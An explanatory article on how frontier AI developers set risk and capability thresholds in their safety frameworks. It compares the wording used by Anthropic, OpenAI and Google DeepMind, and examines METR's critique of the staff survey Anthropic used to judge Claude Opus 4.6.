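# Expert judgement and risk thresholds in AI safety frameworks

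## What risk thresholds are and where expert judgement enters

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy published by a company that builds the most capable AI models. It explains how the company will look for severe dangers in its models and what it will do if it finds any. These dangers are on the scale of a terrorist group with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. Most frameworks rely on thresholds set in advance. If a model crosses one, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Experts, most of them the company's own staff and advisers, decide where to set the thresholds and whether a model has crossed one, with few past incidents to learn from.

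The practice began in September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, reported that only three companies had one. By then the British and South Korean governments had turned the practice into a pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The deadline for their thresholds was the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

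The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, are voluntary. Signatories promise to state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they chose that point, and check whether their models have reached it. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot bring its risk below the threshold. They may define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, or by other factors.

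Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call on large developers to define thresholds or tiers of risk. Although 27 nations committed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had yet published a single authoritative set, so each company still sets its own.

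### Risk and three kinds of threshold

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Analysts can express severity in deaths or money, or by naming an event, such as a successful attack on a power station. They can express likelihood as a percentage or in words such as "unlikely". They estimate likelihood from historical records, models of how the harm would come about, or expert judgement. For frontier AI there are few such records, so analysts rely mostly on modelling and judgement.

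A risk threshold is a limit on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have long used numerical limits of this sort.

A capability threshold is a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards, such as being able to give a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is available only to vetted customers and the other can be downloaded by anyone.

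A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk". A United States executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> until it was rescinded in January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). More training computation has tended to produce more capable models, but its link to harm is loose, and better algorithms weaken it further.

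The three types of threshold trade relevance against ease of measurement. A developer can count training operations before training ends and can test capabilities once a model exists. Risk is what matters, but nobody can measure it directly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability as the working trigger for safeguards, and risk as the ideal standard, though one still too unreliable to decide anything alone. In practice, capability thresholds are also the most common kind, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. METR found them in nine of its twelve frameworks. The Forum's brief also describes a hybrid, the outcome threshold, for which a developer starts from an intolerable result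 and assesses whether a model could uniquely help someone bring it about.

### Two routes from a risk limit to a decision

A company can use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk before release and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most other hazardous industries use risk thresholds this way.

A company can also use the risk limit indirectly, to decide where to set a capability threshold. This requires a risk model, which maps the steps from what an AI system can do to actual harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches one for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals harvest email addresses, write the malware and send convincing phishing messages to small businesses. AI help at each step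 reduces the time and skill they need, so they attack and succeed more often. Once analysts have put a probability on each step, they can work backwards to find how much help an AI model could give before the total risk passed the limit. That amount of help becomes the capability threshold. The company can then test each model for the capability without estimating the whole risk again.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly by the indirect route for now, with the direct comparison as a supplementary check. In both cases, they want the limit to inform the decision without dictating it. They also observe that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was. A threshold set that way can be too strict, since other obstacles may stop the harm. Without a stated risk limit, outsiders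 also cannot tell how much risk the company has accepted.

### Four judgements about one model

A framework that works as intended requires four judgements: which harms to cover, how much risk is acceptable, whether a given model has crossed the threshold, and how much risk remains after safeguards. The examples below illustrate each judgement with Heron, an invented model that is very good at writing and repairing software. All figures about Heron are made up.

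Heron's developer first decides which harms its framework should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the harms that belong in a framework: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools offer, the damage would be severe and widespread, a credible path leads to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. Heron might help students cheat or help a criminal group break into the control systems of a power grid. The developer's security specialists conclude that only the grid attack qualifies. Their conclusion is largely a factual estimate of what attackers could do and what a model could add, but it also requires some value judgement about which kinds of damage count as severe. Raman and colleagues, for instance, would also include large-scale discrimination, whereas most company frameworks concentrate on catastrophic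 misuse.

The developer then sets the limit of acceptable risk, deciding that Heron may raise the yearly chance of a grid attack costing at least $10 billion by no more than one percentage point. No test of Heron could show whether the limit should be one point, a tenth of a point or three points. Two specialists might agree on every probability and still disagree about the limit, because one of them cares more about the medical research that Heron would speed up, or is less willing to put other people's electricity supply at risk. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in setting the limit: harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards should count, and whether it is worse to restrict a safe model or to release a dangerous one. These are value judgements, and the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the companies that currently make them, accepts that they call for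 public discussion and democratic decision-making.

The limit also needs a baseline. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death kills far more people than a 5% rise in a rare one. If the developer measures that increase against a world that already contains a rival's equally helpful model, Heron adds almost no risk. If every company reasons this way, the total risk can climb through small steps that never break anyone's limit, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A baseline fixed at some past date avoids this problem, but it may hold back a careful company while careless ones carry on.

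The third judgement is the threshold determination, which is the decision about whether Heron has crossed the line. The specialists begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. The cases they regard as comparable are called the reference class, and here they choose earlier attacks on industrial control systems. Suppose they estimate from these attacks that twenty groups a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a 10% chance of getting into the network, a 10% chance of reaching the control systems from there, and a 10% chance of doing major damage before the operators react. Multiplying these chances gives each group a one in a thousand chance of completing all three steps, so the yearly risk from twenty groups is about 2%.

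The specialists can now set the capability threshold. If a model raised the chance of the break-in from 10% to 15% and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise from 2% to 3%, which is exactly the permitted increase. The threshold is therefore the ability to make a break-in 1.5 times as likely.

Next they need Heron's uplift, which is how much access to the model raises a person's chance of success at a harmful task, compared with other available tools. They might give Heron to one set of volunteers and ordinary internet access to another, and have both try to break into a practice network. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Experts then have to judge what the results imply for a real power grid attacked by a criminal gang with months to spare. Suppose they conclude that Heron would raise the chance of a break-in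 to 20%, but that anything from 12% to 30% is plausible. At 12%, the yearly risk rises by 0.4 percentage points and Heron is well inside the limit, while at 30% the risk rises by 4 points.

Heron has a true position in that range, even if nobody can establish it before release. How to act on the range is a separate question, which again involves choosing between two kinds of error. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice addresses this by requiring a safety margin, to allow for tests that understate what a model can do and for improvements after the assessment.

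The developer settles on 20%, finds that Heron has crossed the threshold, and adds safeguards. The model refuses suspicious requests, and staff close the accounts of users who look like attackers. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called residual risk, and its size depends on how many of the twenty groups still get useful help.

| Situation | Groups that get help | Yearly risk of a major attack | Rise caused by Heron |
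|---|---|---|---|
| Heron does not exist | 0 of 20 | about 2.0% | none |
| Release without safeguards | 20 of 20 | about 4.0% | 2.0 points |
| Safeguards stop 8 groups | 12 of 20 | about 3.2% | 1.2 points |
| Safeguards stop 16 groups | 4 of 20 | about 2.4% | 0.4 points |

The developer may release Heron if its safeguards stop sixteen groups, but not if they stop only eight. Deciding which number is closer to the truth again requires a factual estimate, this time of how long attackers who have not yet tried would persist. The result also depends on factors other than the safeguards. If Heron's reputation led ten more groups to try, safeguards that stopped four groups in five would still leave a rise of 1.6 points.

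In real frameworks, the value choice is harder to separate from the factual estimates. Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can include an implicit risk tolerance. When a threshold depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help, and no risk limit explains how much help is meaningful, the specialist who judges this also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much danger the public should bear.

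### How experts arrive at their figures

Engineers estimating the risk of a reactor accident can often start from the failure rates of pumps and valves. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that when developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts. How a company consults its experts therefore matters a good deal.

An unguided estimate is one that an expert gives without a set procedure, a defined scale, reference data or feedback on earlier answers. For example, the head of security at Heron's developer might be asked over lunch whether the model is dangerous and reply that the risk is "moderate", but a colleague could use the same word for a risk ten times as large.

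Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert estimates. In a Delphi study, a common form, experts answer the same precisely worded questions separately, see one another's answers, and then revise their own. Heron's developer might ask ten specialists for a best guess and a range for the chance that a group with the model's help breaks into a grid operator's network within a year. Ziosi and colleagues think such methods may be necessary for rare and severe harms, but they list the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI as open problems in the field.

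Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, is the test of a company's estimates, however it collects them. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but if one of Heron's specialists puts the yearly chance of a major grid attack at 2% and another at 4%, they could wait decades to find out which estimate was closer.

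## What the published frameworks say

An expert who may wait decades to learn whether an estimate was right needs at least a clear question to answer. In practice, the wording of a threshold defines that question. METR lists twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and those of smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt one, and their current frameworks overlap enough to compare closely.

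Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November, so the 2025 text remains the best guide to its rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it released the governance document in May.

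### Three wordings for one danger

Each of the three companies has a threshold for models that could help people with limited skill or resources build a biological or chemical weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrase | "significantly help" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
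| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this threshold | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| How large an increase counts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who advises | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal and external experts, as needed |
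| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the group's recommendation | The "appropriate governance function" |

None of the companies states how large an increase would meet its threshold. In a hypothetical trial, 5 in 100 volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task with ordinary internet access, and 8 in 100 complete it with a model's help. One specialist might call the help significant because the success rate rose by 60%, while another might disagree because 92 in 100 people still failed. Both judgements are consistent with Anthropic's threshold.

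OpenAI's word "counterfactual" limits the threshold to help that a novice could not have got from tools available in 2021. This narrows the question a little, but the specialists still have to decide how much extra help counts as "meaningful".

Google DeepMind's phrase is the closest of the three to a true risk threshold, because expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. However, the phrase can be read in two ways. Heron, the invented model from the previous section, was allowed to raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one percentage point, which adds $100 million a year in expected harm. If any increase in the expected harm from severe events counts, then a rise of 0.01 percentage points, worth $1 million a year, would cross the threshold. If the increase must itself be severe in scale, even $100 million might fall short. Specialists who read the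 phrase differently could therefore apply thresholds that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, before estimating any risk.

The companies use similar wording to describe how good their safeguards must be. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In each case the experts must judge both how well the safeguards work and how much risk is tolerable. Google DeepMind also treats any model below its capability levels as an acceptable risk, so a judgement that a model is below those levels also settles whether its risk is acceptable.

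### Where the companies do give numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI give their most precise figures for AI research. Both worry that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind.

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. In its example, developers use three times as much computation in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

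OpenAI sets a much higher figure for its most serious level, Critical. A model reaches this level if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. By Anthropic's arithmetic, a year at five times the normal pace would bring a gain of about 59,000 times. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently, but their experts could each apply their own framework correctly to the same acceleration and reach opposite conclusions. Under OpenAI's alternative test, which has no numerical threshold, a model reaches Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman" research scientist.

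Google DeepMind asks whether progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". To reach its higher level, a model must be able to do the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team. A model that did the work at three times the cost could satisfy Anthropic's cost test but probably not Google DeepMind's.

AI research is easier to quantify partly because developers can observe the evidence directly. Google DeepMind says it can see its own research accelerate, and that it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. A developer cannot observe a terrorist group's laboratory in this way. Even so, Anthropic attaches several conditions to its doubling threshold. The pace of progress must be twice what the company would have expected and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. It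 must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and likely that progress would accelerate further.

The first of those conditions requires experts to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. If other causes would have halved the pace and AI tools exactly made up the loss, the tools would have doubled progress compared with a world without them, but the observed pace would not have changed. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not count as crossing the threshold, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

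OpenAI's framework also quantifies severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack on a power grid that caused $10 billion in damage would fall well below that line on economic damage alone. The framework does not say how likely severe harm may become before OpenAI considers the risk too high, which a complete risk threshold would need to specify.

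A threshold can also be fairly precise without a risk figure. Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for rare human expertise in developing new kinds of biological and chemical weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise need experts from a pool of perhaps a few hundred people. This gives specialists the same team and project to assess and is much more specific than "significantly help", though they may still disagree about whether the model can fill the gap.

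### Who advises and who decides

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Other staff look for weaknesses in the report's methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that must approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

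Anthropic promises a full outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own judgement therefore determines whether it must get an outside review, although the Trust can request one at any time.

OpenAI begins with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the scores are low, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold. High scores are not conclusive, because the group also uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It may, but need not, ask for deeper studies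 or independent expert opinions. The group then recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI may be changing its advisory group's role. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It says the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations about whether its protections are sufficient. The 2025 framework made the group responsible for assessing the safeguards for a release. The softer wording could be loose drafting or could mean that some decisions no longer reach the group.

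Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Expert assessments can help the company set and change these thresholds. If a model triggers an alert but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may adjust the threshold. This is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but it also gives the people who must respond to warnings some control over what triggers them.

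An "appropriate governance function" gives final approval at Google DeepMind, but the account of the process doesn't name a person or committee. The company says it has defined responsibilities at every level, with legal, compliance and safety reviews. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several changes in the April version but found that the governance section was thin and that the whole framework still depended on internal judgement.

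All three companies let their decision-makers take rivals into account, even where the threshold uses a fixed baseline. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Google DeepMind includes rivals' capabilities and safeguards in its assessment of remaining risk, and sets no extra conditions for using them. All three arrangements could still allow the gradual "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules make it harder for this to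 happen unnoticed.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at each company. OpenAI promises not to release a model at its High level until safeguards are in place, and at its Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. Google DeepMind promises not to release a model externally until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of every competitor, though it may choose to delay in others.

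The companies refer to expert consultation, feedback and judgement when describing how they reach a determination, but none describes a structured procedure such as a Delphi study. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and it will use "expert-driven estimates" for quantities that testing cannot supply. It does not explain how experts should produce these estimates.

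### Why developers prefer words

The Frontier Model Forum's members give several reasons in their frameworks for keeping risk estimates qualitative. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024, when it stopped fixing its tests in advance, it argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. It also thought the science was too immature to say how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. OpenAI points out that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened, for which past releases provide no record.

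Numerical estimates can also mislead. Heron's specialists thought it would raise the chance of a break-in to between 12% and 30%. A company that had to compare a single figure with a strict limit would be tempted to choose one from the lower end, and the precise figure would make the choice look scientific. A qualitative judgement at least avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports.

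These are good reasons not to rely entirely on an uncertain estimate or a fixed test, but they are weaker reasons for leaving the limit unstated. A company can choose and publish a limit before it knows whether any model meets it. OpenAI already defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, which suggests that at least part of this is possible now.

Anthropic acknowledges the main drawback of its flexible approach, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. No third party yet has the authority to decide which safety arguments are good enough, so each company judges its own. Anthropic would prefer that third parties make this decision, ideally for every frontier developer.

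### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The other published frameworks have many of the same gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers, then at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, gave a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion.

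Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
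| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The results on risk tolerance are the most relevant to expert judgement. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state how much risk it would tolerate and turn that limit into measurable thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the limit. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check. The researchers argue that outsiders could scrutinise a stated limit and would clearly see if the company later relaxed its standards.

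Risk analysis had the lowest ceiling of the four areas. This gives the developers' case some support, because there may be no reliable method for them to copy when estimating the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Their defence is weaker for governance, where a company can copy an audit committee from a bank. The best governance commitments would earn 75%, yet the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

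The percentages measure how closely a document matches an ideal that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, had helped propose in an earlier paper. A company that scores 34% is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 17%. The researchers say that their scoring involved subjective judgement and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since issued new versions of their frameworks, so their scores describe older texts.

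The thresholds in the three leading frameworks are also vague as currently worded, so that finding does not depend on the exact percentages.

### Promises that are hard to check

Vague language in these frameworks matters more now that governments have begun to use them. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Most of the companies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Such phrases would make a violation hard for an investigator to prove.

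Some commitments are easier to check because an inspector could confirm them from dates and records. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing its Risk Reports on a schedule, showing the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and paying for an outside review of its compliance about once a year. However, the annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

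A framework's text also cannot show whether the company kept to it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had specified safeguards for it. OpenAI had apparently still not published that update on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and set out the safeguards the model would need. Outsiders cannot check those safeguards against the 2025 framework, because it sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level.

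## How developers decided whether models had crossed a threshold

Vague thresholds leave much of the decision to the people who apply them. For a few models, developers and outside reviewers have published enough detail to show how those people decided. The fullest account concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to automating research, and METR then checked Anthropic's reasoning with access to some of the unpublished evidence.

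### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. The rating covered research in any field, but the evidence came from AI research, the field Anthropic's staff understand best. The company treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, on the reasoning that if Opus 4.6 could not do a junior AI researcher's job, it presumably would not soon automate biology or weapons research.

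Anthropic could no longer determine from its tests whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the results to show the limits of their abilities. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months. Respondents could assume modest improvements to the model's tools and to its scaffolding, the software that lets a model run programs and work through long tasks.

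Five of the sixteen participants chose an answer above the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify their answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report's summary was that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

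One of the five never said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would have been more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. Anthropic had disclosed the follow-ups in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, but the Risk Report gave only the unanimous result. METR rated this as a significant problem in its original review, then dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

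### Why METR thought the survey proved little

METR sorted its objections by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the Risk Report's conclusion, significant ones cast real doubt on a claim, and critical ones would probably have changed the conclusion. The updated review contains four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones. These ratings relied on other evidence METR had about Opus 4.6. Without it, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have rated some issues as critical if the answers had been inadequate.

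One significant issue was the answer scale, which counted any chance under 50% as "unlikely". If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, Anthropic would have recorded the same unanimous "unlikely" as if they had all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also doubted that the staff were well calibrated. Its own randomised trials of developer productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work, especially when they had to judge the most that anyone could achieve with a model they had not used for long. It asked Anthropic to report what access the participants had and for how long. A finer answer scale would not solve this problem, because people can be as wrong when they give a percentage as when they choose a word like "unlikely".

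The two remaining significant issues concern the argument built on the survey. Anthropic had looked for full automation, but AI could speed up research enormously before reaching that point. In METR's example, AI systems do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only choose the direction of the research. Such a model might not replace a researcher, but it could still accelerate progress dangerously. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that a lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

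Anthropic also needed a reason to think that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in biology or cybersecurity, because otherwise sixteen AI researchers would be the wrong people to ask. METR thought this order was probably right but wanted the company to argue for it, for instance by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

The three minor issues were the wording, the follow-ups and the number of participants. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's name for its graded sets of safeguards. It told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" ASL 4. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff towards the answer Anthropic seemed to expect.

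The follow-ups could have biased the results in the same direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but people may be less willing to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. Anthropic also contacted only those whose answers implied higher risk. If some people had misread the question in each direction, the follow-ups would have found those who overstated the model's capabilities and missed those who understated them, so the corrected results could be further from the truth than the original ones.

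A unanimous sample of sixteen can miss substantial disagreement among staff. If one in six Anthropic researchers had thought the model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of sixteen would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. A larger survey would measure staff beliefs more precisely but could not show whether those beliefs were right.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it and results on a general index of capability. METR found these helpful but insufficient without outside evidence. Some of the best evidence for Anthropic's decision,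 the months of public use, was not available when it released the model.

### The previous survey set a looser test

Anthropic had also surveyed staff about its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It would treat the research threshold as not crossed if most of those surveyed thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and most also thought it made staff less than three times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a model could easily pass this test and still have crossed the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

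A few months later, five of the sixteen people asked about Opus 4.6 (31%) did not choose the lowest answer at first. This is not quite the result Greenblatt had in mind, because those five had not necessarily said that the model could do the job. But under the Opus 4.5 rule, the other eleven would have been a comfortable majority, and Anthropic would not have needed to follow up with anyone. The follow-ups were an improvement in one respect, because Anthropic treated a minority view as something to explain.

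Like METR, Greenblatt thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, though for reasons the company had not published. He expected Opus 4.5 to resemble earlier models and gave weight to METR's measurements of the length of tasks such models could complete. He would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He wanted Anthropic to publish its exact questions, survey people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and develop harder tests based on tasks that take a person a week or more. He also thought it would be fairly reasonable for the company to say openly that it could not evaluate these abilities well and was giving its best guess.

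### Ruling out and failing to rule out

Greenblatt and METR both accepted that the models were probably below the threshold, but they doubted whether Anthropic had shown this with enough confidence. How much confidence is enough depends on who bears the burden of proof. A company can add safeguards only once it has evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can add them unless it has evidence that the model has *not* crossed. These two rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

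Comparing the cost of unnecessary safeguards with the harm from omitting necessary ones can help a company choose between the rules. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm from a model that had crossed the threshold, they would be worth their price whenever the chance of crossing was above 2%, because 2% of $1 billion is $20 million. The table compares this 2% limit with a rule that requires safeguards only when a model has more likely than not crossed the threshold.

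| Expert's estimate that the model has crossed | Answer recorded on a scale like the Opus 4.6 survey's | Safeguards if crossing must be more likely than not | Safeguards unless the chance is below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Unlikely | No | No |
| 10% | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| 40% | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| 60% | A higher answer | Yes | Yes |

The survey's lowest answer is adequate for the more lenient rule but almost useless for the stricter one, because it does not distinguish a 1% chance from a 40% chance. Anthropic had set out to rule out a dangerous capability, but its question could show only that the capability was less likely than not to be present.

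Some developers have applied stricter safeguards without establishing that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which added security measures and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. It applied them because it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

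On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. More than three weeks later, it announced that the model had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" served as a provisional status, which let OpenAI tighten its controls on the model before completing its assessment. For Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, by contrast, the doubt itself was the reason for the safeguards.

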